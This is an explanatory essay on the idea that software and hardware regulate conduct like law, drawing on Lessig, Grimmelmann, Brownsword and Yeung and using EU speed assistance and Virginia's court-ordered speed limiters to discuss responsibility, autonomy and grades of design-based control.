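# Code as regulation: how the design of everyday computing shapes conduct and moral responsibility

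## Regulation, responsibility and computers in everyday objects

Code as regulation is the idea that software and hardware ("code") can govern what people do in much the way that laws do. A legislature can forbid driving above 50 km/h in a town and fine those who do, while an engineer can build a car that cannot exceed that speed there. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the idea widely known in legal philosophy and the ethics of technology. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword asked what happens to people's sense of right and wrong when the things around them make it impossible to do wrong.

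In this literature, regulation means a deliberate attempt to influence someone's conduct. The regulator is whoever makes the attempt, and the regulatee is the person it is aimed at. A speed hump regulates every driver who crosses it, but a steep hill that slows traffic does not, because nobody put it there for that purpose. A regulator can be a state, but it can also be an employer who fits a badge reader to a storeroom door or a parent who sets a time limit on a child's tablet.

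Law, the most familiar form of regulation, works by addressing people. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, the legal philosopher Lucy describes how lawmakers set a standard, try to secure compliance through incentives and threats, and penalise those who do not comply. This presupposes people who can understand a rule, think about it and adjust their conduct, and who can therefore also decide to break it. Lucy remarks that he could order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October each year, but that the order would be silly because trees can neither understand nor obey it.

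Regulators have also always been able to control conduct through physical objects, which work even when people do not understand the rule. A fence keeps out the walker who cannot read the "private" notice as surely as the one who has read it and disagrees. Lucy counts fences, safes, vehicle immobilisers and even the pyramids as early instances, so regulating through objects may well be as old as regulating through rules, although the objects can now do new things.

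### Ubiquitous computing

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 for a future in which networked computers would sit inside ordinary objects and places, mostly unnoticed. *The Computer for the 21st Century*, his 1991 article setting out the programme, begins with the claim that "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." His first example is writing, which appears on street signs and sweet wrappers and which literate people take in without noticing that they are reading. His second is the electric motor. A factory around 1900 ran its machines from a single engine through shafts and pulleys, whereas the manual of a typical car in Weiser's day listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids that the driver didn't think about. Weiser expected computers to become just as unnoticed, with hundreds of them in a room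 and people no more conscious of them than of the wiring in the walls.

Weiser's laboratory had working prototypes. Staff wore badges about the size of an identity card that identified them by infrared to receivers around the building. The system forwarded telephone calls to whichever room a person was in, showed receptionists where everyone was, and opened doors only to the right badge. Weiser stressed that none of this required artificial intelligence, because a computer can adapt usefully if it can detect which room it is in. He presented the system as a convenience, but the doors also regulated conduct. Somebody decided who could enter, and the badge, receiver and lock enforced that decision every time, without a guard or a rule that anyone could read.

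Later researchers worked out the programme in more detail. Langheinrich, Coroamă and colleagues, in *Living in a Smart Environment*, reduce it to two principles: give everyday objects the ability to compute, sense and communicate, and use the context to anticipate what the user wants. Bohn, Coroamă and colleagues, in *Disappearing Computers Everywhere*, point out that an object can appear smart by responding aptly to its surroundings without being intelligent. The philosopher Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, discusses a European offshoot of Weiser's idea in which household objects build up a profile of each user and adjust to it. In one scenario he quotes, a refrigerator tracks what a family eats, collects prices from five supermarkets and sends the order to the cheapest.

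Cars are now a firmer example than refrigerators, because governments have made the technology compulsory. Intelligent speed assistance detects the speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. It became mandatory in all new cars sold in the European Union in July 2024, as scheduled in the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. New cars and vans have also needed emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

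### One loop in one car

Systems of this kind sense, decide and act in a repeating loop. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical rules for speed assistance in enough detail to trace one cycle of this loop.

In the best current systems, a camera reads road signs, a satellite receiver fixes the car's position, and a digital map supplies the recorded limit for that stretch of road. Software combines these inputs into a single number, known in the rules as the perceived speed limit. If the map and a numerical sign disagree, the software must use the sign. It then compares the perceived limit with the speedometer. A reading up to 1 km/h over counts as equal to the limit, and the manufacturer may allow a further tolerance of up to 3 per cent, so in a 100 km/h zone a warning might not start until about 103 km/h. Depending on the model,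 the system responds with an audible warning, a vibration or other physical signal, or by holding down the car's speed. The process repeats on each new stretch of road without any request from the driver.

The rules define the perceived limit separately from the applicable limit, which is set by law. The distinction makes sense because signs go missing, vandals damage them and bad weather hides them. In Virginia, some drivers have a stricter device that holds the car to the limit, and Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*, describes complaints of satellite positions drifting on to a neighbouring road. He gives the example of a car on a 65 mph highway whose device has placed it on the 35 mph street alongside. Such a device always enforces an estimate of the legal limit, though the estimate may be right on most roads.

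### How this differs from a fence or a lock

A fence blocks everyone equally, whereas a badge-controlled door can admit the cleaner in the evening and the director at any hour, and refuse both once they have left the firm. Langheinrich and colleagues examined car insurance priced by how far, when and where each customer drives, so that the cost of a trip would depend on who makes it and in what conditions. An ordinary lock also distinguishes between people to a limited extent, since it opens only for someone with the key, but it doesn't record who used the key or limit access to certain times.

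Software, unlike a fence, can be changed from a distance, and one change can reach every device that runs it. The European rules on speed assistance require manufacturers to give drivers easy access to updates, where these are necessary, for a reasonable part of the vehicle's life. Brey argues that a third party on the network can also impose its will on the user through the way an object behaves. His example is a car that will not open its door for a driver who has stopped in a no-parking zone. Devices can also send information back. Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, a speed limiter must keep an electronic log, with a system able to deliver the data to the supervising authority within 24 hours.

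The last difference is that networked computers can be in the home, the car, the workplace and the street at once, while a fence guards only one field. Lucy calls this condition "everyware" and observes that regulation can then operate on people without friction and even without their awareness. If a designer has removed some of a person's options in advance, that person may never learn that there was a decision to object to, whereas a walker who meets a fence at least learns that somebody wants to keep him out.

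### One speed limit in three forms

Speed limits are a stock example in this field. Take a limit of 50 km/h through a town, and three cars.

Authorities enforce speed limits on ordinary cars through fines. They post the limit on signs, publish the penalties and station police or cameras to catch offenders. Nothing in the car responds to the signs, so the driver can speed and will sometimes get away with it.

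The warning car alerts its driver to the speed limit but lets her exceed it. The EU takes this approach. Its vehicle safety law, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires that drivers be able to exceed the speed the system prompts and to switch speed assistance off, though it comes back on at the next start. According to the ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, some systems cut engine power at the limit, but the driver can override this by pushing the pedal further down.

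The capped car cannot exceed the limit. The closest device in use is one that Virginia courts have been able to order since 1 July 2026 for drivers convicted of reckless speeding or racing. According to the Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*, it uses satellite positioning to find the posted limit and automatically prevents the car from exceeding it. At a demonstration reported in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*, the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. By November 2026 about 100 Virginians had the device, and Hurd lists five more states and New York City with similar programmes under way.

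Even this device caps a car's speed incompletely. The driver may override it twice on each drive, for 30 seconds and by no more than 5 mph. It cannot apply the brakes, so a car that enters a slower zone keeps its speed until the driver slows it. VASAP, the state agency in charge, acknowledges in its *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP) Client Portal* that the device also does not cover temporary limits around schools and roadworks. A cap with no override and no gaps is for now best treated as a thought experiment, though it raises the philosophical questions most sharply.

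### Three things called responsibility

"The driver is responsible for keeping to the limit" can mean that she has an obligation to keep to it. It can also mean that she is aware of the obligation and takes it seriously, as a "responsible driver" does. Or it can mean that she is answerable, and must explain herself, pay or take the blame if things go wrong. The three usually occur together, which is perhaps why one word has served for all of them, but one can easily be present without another. A driver who passes a sign hidden behind a branch may have an obligation without being aware of it. A parent who pays for a window that a child broke is answerable for damage the parent didn't cause.

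Suppose the driver of the ordinary car misses the 50 km/h sign. In the warning car, the alarm would sound and she would realise what the limit is. That would change her awareness but not her obligation, since the limit was 50 all along. She would also remain just as answerable, because the European Commission laid down the principle that the driver is "always responsible" for obeying the traffic rules and that the device only assists. It did so because damaged or confusing signs can mislead the system.

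The legal duty to obey the speed limit still applies to the driver of a capped car, though one might doubt whether a person can have a duty she has no means of breaching. In Virginia, the agency treats exceeding the limit as a violation of the programme and reports speeding charges to the court or the licensing authority. The cap could, however, reduce the driver's awareness of the limit. Lucy argues that her knowledge of the limit and her choice to comply with it become redundant, since the car will keep to 50 whether or not she has read the sign. She may still learn the limit from the car itself. In the Virginia demonstration, a shrill alarm sounded as the driver pushed against the cap, and a person who hears that several times a day may know more about local speed limits than her neighbour in an ordinary car. Whether drivers of capped cars do stop paying attention to limits cannot be determined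 from the design without evidence of how they behave.

Answerability can shift from one person to another while people's obligations, and their knowledge of them, stay the same. Suppose a Virginian in the programme lends his car to his sister, who tampers with the device. She is obliged to leave it alone, and a compulsory warning label on the device tells her so. Yet VASAP informs its clients that they are "solely responsible" for all activity on their device, including when someone else drives. The programme therefore makes the brother answerable for his sister's conduct, though she may face criminal charges too. The manufacturer may be answerable for faults in the equipment, since the statute requires it to carry insurance for product liability and installation errors. If a device holds a car to 35 mph on a 65 mph highway and a lorry runs into the back of it, somebody will have to answer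 for the crash, even though the driver may have kept every traffic rule and known that she was doing so.

### Agency and autonomy

A regulatee's agency is their capacity to know their situation, deliberate about it and act on it. Many animals seem to have agency, and so does a person who pursues every craving without questioning it.

Autonomy is the capacity to judge one's own desires and decide which of them to act on. A late driver who wants to speed, considers that desire and decides not to act on it is exercising autonomy.

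Lucy takes this account of autonomy from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Brey uses a wider one, self-governance, which also includes the freedom to carry out what one has decided. The capped car reduces the driver's agency over speed by taking an action away from her, but she can still reflect on her wish to speed and disapprove of it. The cap therefore leaves most of her autonomy intact on the narrower definition, but reduces it on Brey's because she can no longer carry out a decision to go faster.

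## The claim that code regulates conduct

The idea that a speed cap in a car is a form of regulation, like a posted speed limit, grew out of an argument about the early internet. At a conference in Chicago in the mid-1990s, the judge Frank Easterbrook told internet lawyers that there was no more a "law of cyberspace" than a "law of the horse". Courts hear cases about horses that bolt, kick or are sold, but he saw little to gain from studying them as one subject. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that lawyers could learn something general from the internet, because it drew attention to a way of controlling people that they had neglected. He developed the argument in a book the same year, which he later revised as *Code version 2.0* (2006).

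Lessig was also arguing against the internet's early enthusiasts, who thought no government could control it. John Perry Barlow told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." Lessig thought Barlow and his allies had mistaken a feature of the internet's design for something that could not be changed. The early internet did not require users to reveal who or where they were, so the authorities had trouble finding them. Engineers could build a network that did require this, and its users would then be easy to regulate.

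### Four constraints on one person

Lessig draws the regulated person as a "pathetic" dot constrained by four forces: law, social norms, the market and architecture. His example is a smoker. The law stops shops from selling cigarettes to the young and bans smoking on aircraft. Social norms make it rude to light up in someone else's car without asking. The market sets the price of a packet. Architecture covers how the cigarette is made. A strong smell limits where people can smoke it, and added nicotine makes smoking harder to give up. Each force constrains smoking in its own way, and the regulation of the smoker is the sum of these constraints.

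These constraints take effect at different times. Someone who breaks into a neighbour's air-conditioned house while the neighbour is away may later face a court and the contempt of other neighbours. The lock on the door works immediately, and so does the market, since a shop will not hand over an air conditioner without payment. Lessig adds that people can feel a later penalty in advance. For example, someone who has absorbed the rule against cheating on taxes does not weigh the risk of prison when filing each year.

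Architecture also works without anyone applying it. A legal penalty requires police, prosecutors and judges to act, and social disapproval requires neighbours to notice, but a lock holds while everyone is asleep. It even stops a thief who doesn't know it is there, whereas a secret law deters nobody. Lessig uses the launching of nuclear missiles to show what can be lost when nobody has to apply a rule. The original design relied on crews in the silos to carry out the order, and tests showed this was unreliable because each crew member had to decide whether to obey. Wiring every missile to a button on the president's desk would fix this by removing the crews' judgement, which some people might have wanted to keep.

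Cohen (2023) describes the scheme as a "simple, flat taxonomy" of forces that supposedly differ in kind and origin. Lessig's own remarks partly support this criticism. He points out that markets depend on property and contract law for their existence, and that norms help determine what people may buy and sell. The four forces are perhaps better understood as a checklist for changing behaviour than as a theory of where social order comes from.

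### How law works through the other three

The scheme can serve as a checklist of the different ways a government can pursue the same goal. A government that wants more people to wear seatbelts can order them to. It can also fund a campaign that makes going unbelted shameful, subsidise insurers who charge belted drivers less, or require manufacturers to fit an ignition that won't start until the driver buckles up. Only the order addresses drivers directly, while the other measures influence them by changing norms, prices or the car.

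Lessig does not treat control through objects as sinister in itself. He suggests that a legislature could deter car radio theft by threatening thieves with life imprisonment, or manufacturers could do so by electronically locking each radio to one car so that it works in no other. He prefers the electronic lock, which may well cost less and is certainly less barbaric.

Lessig's most fully developed example is keeping pornography from children. In an American shop of the 1990s, the law forbade sales to minors, shopkeepers who made them faced disgrace, and the price was beyond most children's pocket money. All of this depended on the physical fact that a child at a counter looks like a child. Lessig concedes that a child might try a moustache or stilts, but disguises are expensive and not very effective.

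A website, by contrast, could not tell whether a request for a page came from an adult or a nine-year-old. The market constraint had also weakened, since a distributor could send a picture to a million people for the price of an internet connection, and thousands of sites gave samples away. The norm against supplying such material to children was as strong as ever, but even a seller who wanted to respect it could not know whom to refuse.

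Congress tried twice to solve the problem by threatening publishers with penalties. The Supreme Court struck down the main provisions of the first statute in 1997, and the courts blocked its narrower successor. Lessig proposed changing the architecture instead. In his 1999 version, the law would require browser makers to include a children's mode that parents could lock with a password. The browser would signal to each site that its user was a minor, and the site would have to withhold adult material and not collect data about the child.

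By 2006 Lessig had reversed the direction of the signal, proposing a law that would require publishers to attach an invisible tag to material harmful to minors. A browser in children's mode would hide anything with the tag, and adults would not need to show identification. He reasoned that publishers know best what is on their pages and households know best who is using the computer, so each should supply that information. The law would change the architecture of websites, and demand from parents would then create a market for browsers that could read the tags. Some children would get around the filter, but he thought it was enough for a law to improve things.

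American law has since taken the approach Lessig hoped to avoid. In June 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, upheld a Texas statute that requires pornographic sites to verify the age of their visitors, including adults. Both designs are meant to keep children out, but they require very different things of everyone else. Lessig had warned in 1999 about identity systems that certify more than the task requires, because a government or company can later use the extra information to control access to other things.

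### East Coast code and West Coast code

Lessig distinguishes "East Coast code", the statutes that Congress passes in Washington to command people in words, from "West Coast code", the instructions that programmers in places like Silicon Valley build into the systems people use. Brownsword later borrowed these labels for his own argument about moral choice.

The US government's power over code depends on who writes it. Congress could do little about software from hobbyists and university researchers, but it can easily reach a company with offices, products and shareholders. Lessig's evidence is the American restriction on exporting encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the recipient can read them. Enthusiasts laughed at the rule, since anyone with some skill could get the software elsewhere. But Netscape and IBM would not sell products that broke federal regulations, so the rule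 held back the commercial software that would have used encryption. Congress went further with telephones. When digital networks made wiretapping difficult, it required telephone companies to choose a design that the police could tap. The law gave callers no new rule to obey, and most had no reason to notice the change.

West Coast code can also override East Coast code. Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox, described "trusted systems" with which a publisher could sell the right to read a book once, or to read it without copying from it. Copyright law allows readers to quote a short passage or write a parody without permission, and every copyright eventually expires, but programmers need not build those allowances into their systems. Lessig observes that the law has special penalties for stealing cars and aeroplanes but none for stealing skyscrapers, because nobody can carry off a skyscraper.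 Stefik's design would likewise prevent readers from using a book in ways the publisher had not permitted, including ways the statute still allowed.

### Reidenberg's Lex Informatica

The American legal scholar Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, had already argued that "Technological capabilities and system design choices impose rules on participants." Grimmelmann (2005) calls him the most important precursor of the slogan "code is law", and Lessig credits him in the 2006 edition. Reidenberg took his title from *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants carried from country to country, independently of local rulers. Katyal (2022) explains in *Lex Reformatica* that Reidenberg likened those merchants to internet users, who also constantly cross borders and run into conflicting laws.

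Reidenberg and Lessig agreed that technology makes rules, and both rejected the idea that the internet was lawless. Kaminski (2023) reads Reidenberg as holding that law would inevitably arise there from people's practices and needs. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to recognise and encourage technical rules, while Lessig worried more about what governments and companies would do with such rules once they understood how effective the rules were.

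### The argument in four steps

Without its internet examples, Lessig's case comes down to something like this:

1. Whatever reliably constrains conduct regulates it.
2. Code reliably constrains conduct.
3. People make code, and they could make it differently.
4. So the people who make code have power over those who use it, and that power needs justifying.

The conclusion also depends on the moral assumption that anyone with power over others owes them reasons. Lessig takes this from the constitutional theorist Bruce Ackerman, who thinks it is right to ask "Why?" of every exercise of power. Lessig understands power as any constraint that people can do something about. The rules of a computer network are therefore political because somebody chose them, unlike the spot where a meteor lands, which nobody could have changed.

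### Low bridges and the question of intention

If regulation has to be deliberate, then not every reliable constraint regulates. A steep hill reliably slows people down, but nobody designed it to. Lessig uses the word more loosely, and says that even his inability to see through walls regulates snooping.

The best-known test case is a set of bridges on Long Island. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who planned New York's roads and parks for decades, deliberately built the overpasses on the island's parkways too low for buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, would have had trouble reaching the public beach Moses created. Lessig repeated the story as fact in 1999 and 2006. The story comes from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

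The German sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged this account in a 1999 essay, *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* He pointed out that the authorities had already banned buses and other commercial vehicles from the parkways, and that visitors without cars had other ways to get to the beach. A road closed to buses and lorries doesn't need tall bridges, so these may have been built low simply to save money. But Caro reported a colleague of Moses as saying that legislators can always change a law, while a bridge is hard to tear down once it is up. If that is accurate, Moses wanted the low bridges as insurance against a repeal of the ban. However, this is one associate's recollection, and later writers have relied on it too heavily.

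Lessig's argument does not depend on the story about Moses. Even if Moses thought only about the cost of concrete, the buses would still not have fitted under his bridges had the state later lifted the ban. Lessig's better example is buildings that can be entered only by stairs, which shut out people in wheelchairs although the architect probably meant them no harm. The Americans with Disabilities Act makes builders change such designs, and nobody has to prove malice before asking for a ramp. Intention matters for whether Moses deserves blame and whether his bridges count as regulation in the strict sense, but much less for whether someone should now have to defend or remove the obstacle. The first step of the argument should therefore make the weaker claim that code constrains people, and that it regulates them when somebody designed it to. The demand for justification still follows, because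 people could change the constraint.

Legal theorists have a different objection, that the scheme leaves out how a law looks to those who accept it. A legal limit on pollution expresses a society's judgement about what companies ought to do, and a company can share that judgement, whereas a filter on a chimney need not express anything. Lessig admits the difference but asks his readers to ignore it for a while and imagine the regulatee as a "maximizing entity", a sort of machine that responds only to the burdens placed on it. This may work well for predicting how many drivers will speed, but if one driver keeps to 50 because she thinks she should and another because her car goes no faster, it treats both cases as the same result, reached by different tools.

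### Is software a kind of architecture?

In *Regulation by Software* (2005), Grimmelmann argues that software is a form of regulation in its own right, and that Lessig is mistaken to treat it as the internet's version of walls and roads. Like a wall, software is automated, since it runs without further human decisions, and immediate, since it prevents an act instead of punishing it later. But it is also plastic, which makes it more like law. Programmers can build almost any system of rules that they can describe precisely, including rules that a wall could not enforce, such as those of the badge-controlled door.

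Grimmelmann draws four consequences from this combination. One is that software follows rules to an extreme degree. A legislature can require drivers to go at a "reasonable" speed and leave the police and courts to decide what that means on an icy morning, but a programmer has to supply a number or a formula that produces one.

Software can also be opaque, in that the people subject to it may have no reasonable way to find out what it permits and forbids. Lessig gives the example of chat rooms on AOL, an early online service, which admitted at most 23 people. The company could as easily have chosen 230, but users probably took the limit for a technical one. A more serious case is the commercial filtering software that parents and libraries installed to block pornography. Lessig complains that it also blocked much else, that its makers kept their lists of blocked sites secret, and that they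 listed some sites merely for criticising the filter.

Another consequence is that people cannot ignore a program's decision to block them. A police officer may let a speeding driver go, and the driver may gamble that she will. Someone blocked by a program can at best try to undo the decision afterwards. Programs that only advise are much easier to ignore, since a driver can let an alarm ring.

Software can also fail suddenly. Hackers can exploit how easy it is to change, and because it runs automatically, nobody reviews its unintended results as they occur. A faulty update can reach every car of a given model overnight, whereas a neglected wall usually crumbles slowly and in one place.

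Grimmelmann uses these features to judge when software is the right tool. He predicts that it will work well for online auctions and electronic stock exchanges but run into trouble when publishers use it to restrict the copying of music and films. The contrast makes sense because traders want exact rules that apply instantly to everybody, whereas copyright exceptions require judgement about what counts as a parody or a fair quotation. Code is therefore a reliable constraint mainly where the situation needs an exact rule and a sudden breakdown would be tolerable.

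### Users who find a way round

In a talk printed as SCL's *Iron Laws of Cyberspace* (2004), the director of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that "code is law" is too deterministic. He had once told a class in the United States that Michael Jackson's new CD was designed to prevent copying. The next day his students, who were studying communication rather than computer science, were sharing instructions for copying it. He also recalled that in 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had described the new electronic media as inherently "technologies of freedom". Less than twenty years later, Lessig saw much the same machines as technologies of control. The director concluded that technical features alone do not determine a technology's effect on society, and that code is meaningless if users reject it.

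Lessig answers part of this by pointing out that locks are worth having even though burglars can pick them. He compares internet users to cattle behind a wire fence: "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals." Most people will not spend an evening defeating a control that only slightly inconveniences them. This is plausible for the badge-controlled door and the speed cap, where each person would have to do the work and take the risk alone, but less so for copying, where one student who finds a method can quickly share it with the whole class.

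People can also write code to escape a law. The legal scholar Tim Wu argued this about file-sharing programs, which allowed millions of people to exchange music in defiance of copyright. Acorroni (2025), in *From codex to code*, discusses Wu's suggestion that such tools matter most to individuals and to large, disorganised groups, who are badly placed to lobby a legislature. If Wu is right, code can shift power towards the regulated as well as away from them. Acorroni thinks Wu underrates how far code governs ordinary behaviour, and attributes the success of file-sharing partly to a copyright law that no longer matched what people do online. Both could be right, because a system that some users can escape still constrains the others just as much.

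### Who is able to change the code

Firms and courts can change code too, sometimes quickly. Lessig describes a dispute in late 1998 that began when users at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that their email was not getting through. A private group called ORBS kept a blacklist of mail systems that it considered too open to senders of junk mail, and it had added MIT without notice. Hewlett-Packard relied on the list, so its computers rejected MIT's messages. MIT's network manager planned to retaliate by refusing mail from Hewlett-Packard. Then the company that connected ORBS to the internet decided that ORBS had broken its terms of service and cut it off, and MIT's messages began to get through again. The constraint was temporary, but a private group had imposed it and a private company had ended it for its own reasons, and the people whose email was blocked had no say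 in either decision.

Courts offer a more public remedy. In the United States, makers of garage-door openers tried to keep out competitors by using a 1998 law against breaking digital locks, and lost. Lessig stresses that judges play no part in the ordinary operation of code. A judge asked to enforce a contract can refuse to carry out a term that is unfair or against public policy. Software that enforces its own terms acts before any judge hears of it, leaving the user to decide whether the matter is worth a lawsuit.

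These examples count against the idea of perfect control, but they support the claim that code could be designed differently. A better challenge to that claim is that programmers often have little freedom. The Oxford director borrowed the phrase "electronic concrete" for large systems that many teams have built up over decades and nobody can now easily redesign. He also noticed how closely programmers follow the law. The developers of an electronic voter guide he studied constantly debated the legal status of their design decisions. A single programmer may therefore have no more real choice than a bricklayer, and those who can order or pay for a redesign are the ones who need to justify their power.

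### What the makers owe

Lessig asks governments that regulate through code to do so openly, and no more broadly than their purpose requires. To illustrate the danger of hidden regulation, he cites the Reagan administration's rule barring doctors in federally funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning. A patient would naturally take her doctor's silence, or the prescribed evasive answer, for medical advice rather than government policy. A constraint inside a program can hide its origin in the same way, and voters cannot punish a government for a choice they take to be a technical necessity.

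Some libertarians answered that competition between companies would constrain code better than governments could. Lessig replied in *Code version 2.0* that opposing government involvement in principle does not prevent it, because well-organised industries get their laws anyway. By his count, Congress had passed 24 laws on copyright in ten years and only one on junk email, though the estimates he cites put the cost of junk email far higher than that of piracy.

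Later writers have found even Lessig too wary of the state. Katyal looks back on decades of light regulation and quotes Lessig's 2004 remark that overregulation "stifles creativity" as typical of his generation. One case she discusses is a lawsuit over a Facebook feature that let advertisers hide housing advertisements from people of particular races. Those people would not have known they had anything to complain about. Katyal concludes that reformers should attend to the design of such systems before they cause harm, instead of relying on remedies afterward.

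Acorroni reaches a similar view through the legal scholar Diver, who would apply tests of legitimacy like those for statutes to code while developers are still writing it. She contrasts him with Lessig, who on her reading wants governments to step in afterwards. The contrast is too sharp, since Lessig's children's browser was a design requirement that would have applied before any child used it. She also attributes to Lessig the belief that the internet was free by nature, which he describes in order to reject. Diver's real addition is to direct scrutiny at the methods and programs developers use, which he treats as a kind of legislature that outsiders should be able to inspect.

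Scrutinizing a technology at the design stage requires people to know already what they want from it, and Tien doubts that they always do. He observes that norms such as privacy often develop as people live with a new technology and argue about it, so a government that regulates through architecture may distort the norms people would later have used to judge that architecture. For example, people who have only used telephones built for tapping may never come to expect their calls to be private.

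## From warnings to locks: how strongly a design can steer

A chime that sounds when a driver passes 50 km/h and a cap that holds her car at 50 both regulate her driving, but only the chime lets her choose to go faster. Writers divide the range between such devices in different ways. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) describes a spectrum from soft measures, which support a legal rule, to hard ones, which limit what people can do in practice. *Lex Machina* (Gavaghan, 2017) describes in-car systems that "prompt, nudge or compel" drivers. A slightly finer division has seven grades of control.

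| Grade | Example for a 50 km/h limit | What sets it apart from the grade before |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The dashboard shows the limit and the car's speed. | (Weakest grade: facts and no more.) |
| Persuasion | A roadside display shows a frowning face to drivers over the limit. | The designer has added an appeal to the facts. |
| Nudge | Speed assistance comes back on at every start. | It can work on someone who pays no attention to any message. |
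| Added effort or cost | A speed hump jolts a car that crosses it fast. | Someone who has already decided to speed loses something by it. |
| Block with an override | The car stays at 50 until the driver presses a release button. | The usual action fails, and she has to take a further step. |
| Block without an override | The car stays at 50 whatever the driver does. | The designer has provided no way past. |
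| Automation | The car drives itself at 50. | The driver no longer performs the task. |

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in 2008. They meant a way of arranging choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly altering their financial incentives. One of their examples is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. A customer may take the fruit without noticing the arrangement, whereas a poster about healthy eating can only affect people who look at it. The line between persuasion and nudging is not always clear. *Regulation by design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024) counts the smiling or frowning speed display as a nudge because it plays on drivers' emotions.

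A customer who came for the cake need only reach a little further to get it. A speed hump makes speeding uncomfortable, but a determined driver can still accelerate. A block prevents this. A driver in Virginia's programme who presses the pedal at the limit goes no faster unless she uses one of her two overrides. An override is a control that the designer has provided, so a driver who cuts a wire has defeated the device rather than overridden it.

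Automation can replace either the person who follows a rule or the person who applies it. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Yeung (2016) gives ticket machines as an example of automated decision-making. These machines replace the clerk, but the traveller still has to buy a ticket. Only a design that takes over the task of the person being regulated, as a self-driving car does, belongs at the far end of the scale.

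Brownsword mainly distinguishes designs that discourage an act from designs that prevent it. In *Law, Technology and Society*, also from 2019, he compares a shop whose exit gates sound an alarm with one whose doors stay shut until the customer has paid. The alarm supports the rule against theft, but a thief can still run. The locked doors replace the rule, and he calls this kind of control technological management.

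The grades rank designs by how much choice they leave the user, which may not match how much they change behaviour. Many people never change a default setting, so a nudge may well affect more journeys than a block that half the owners have disconnected.

### Whose wishes a device serves

Brey (2006), in *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology*, focuses more on whose wishes a device serves than on how strongly it steers people. He defines a behaviour-steering technology as one whose main functions include making users act as some other party in control of it wants, whether or not the users want to. Usually a government, a standards body or the organisation that commissioned the device has ordered that function. The definition covers different strengths of steering, since Brey applies it to heavy hotel keys as well as to cars that will not start.

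The category of behaviour-steering technology leaves out devices that restrain people at their own request. Gavaghan mentions a Mercedes van with a speed limiter that drivers can set for themselves to avoid speeding by accident. If a delivery firm set the same limiter and locked it, the van would become a behaviour-steering technology without any change to its parts.

In a 2008 chapter on regulation by design, Yeung distinguished designs that encourage people to change their behaviour, such as speed warnings, from designs that reduce the harm if people carry on as before, such as airbags, and designs that prevent the harmful act, such as speed caps. The first four grades all encourage, while blocks and automation prevent. Airbags have no place on the scale, because they protect a driver without changing how she drives. They do not count as regulation if regulation means influencing conduct,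 and Yeung would widen the definition to include them.

### Nudges that adjust themselves

Yeung's "hypernudge" is a nudge that software keeps adjusting using data about the person it steers. She compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither compels the driver, but the hump is fixed, while the software tracks the car and the traffic to suggest a route. If the driver ignores a turn, the software suggests a new route from the car's current position.

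Data flows through such a system in three directions. The system uses a growing profile of the individual to rearrange her choices as her behaviour and surroundings change. It also sends data back to the company, which can store it and put it to other uses. Finally, it adjusts what she sees in response to trends across the whole population of users. The software thus carries out every stage of regulation continuously, setting a standard, checking behaviour against it and trying to bring behaviour into line.

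Search engines show how much a design can influence people without closing off any option. A query may return hundreds of thousands of web pages, and the user is free to read them all, but she will probably look only at the first page or two of results. Whoever ranks the results therefore strongly influences what she reads.

Yeung considers hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, partly because Facebook can affect millions of people with one change, while a speed hump affects a car or two at a time. But affecting many people is different from having power over any one of them. A driver usually follows a navigation app because she wants to arrive sooner, so the fact that she follows it is poor evidence that it could lead her somewhere she did not want to go. Yeung's worry is stronger when the company and the user want different things, as when advertisers pay for the top places in a list of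 search results. In those cases the hypernudge also meets Brey's definition of a behaviour-steering technology.

Yeung's later taxonomy, in *Algorithmic regulation*, treats strength as only one way these systems vary. She classifies them by whether their standards are fixed or adaptive, whether they rely on past data or on predictions, and whether they act automatically or only recommend. Combining the three pairs gives eight types. The European warning system and the Virginian cap differ mainly in whether they act or only advise. An insurer could send warnings to customers whom its model expected to speed. Those warnings would rely on prediction and in this respect be more intrusive than either device, although drivers could ignore them.

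### Hard code and soft code

Prifti and colleagues reviewed 174 articles and found three methods of regulating by design. "Hardcoding" builds in rigid rules that apply regardless of context. "Softcoding" uses rules that respond to context and leave users more choice. The third method is to assess a design's risks, for example through a data protection impact assessment.

Prifti and colleagues then distinguish three practices by their aim and by who or what has to comply. Compliance by design aims to make users meet a list of requirements, as when a platform's filter stops them from uploading illegal material. Value creation by design promotes a value such as privacy for its own sake, perhaps through graphics that make a privacy notice easier to understand. Optimisation by design makes the technology itself meet a standard, for instance by having a healthcare robot anonymise its data. They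 call the robot a regulatee, a word that usually refers to a person.

This classification helps to identify which forms of regulation by design an objection applies to. Complaints that such regulation is rigid and restricts people's autonomy mostly concern compliance by design, and have little bearing on a clearer privacy notice. The classification is less useful for judging how strongly a device steers people, because compliance by design can work through a nudge or a lock.

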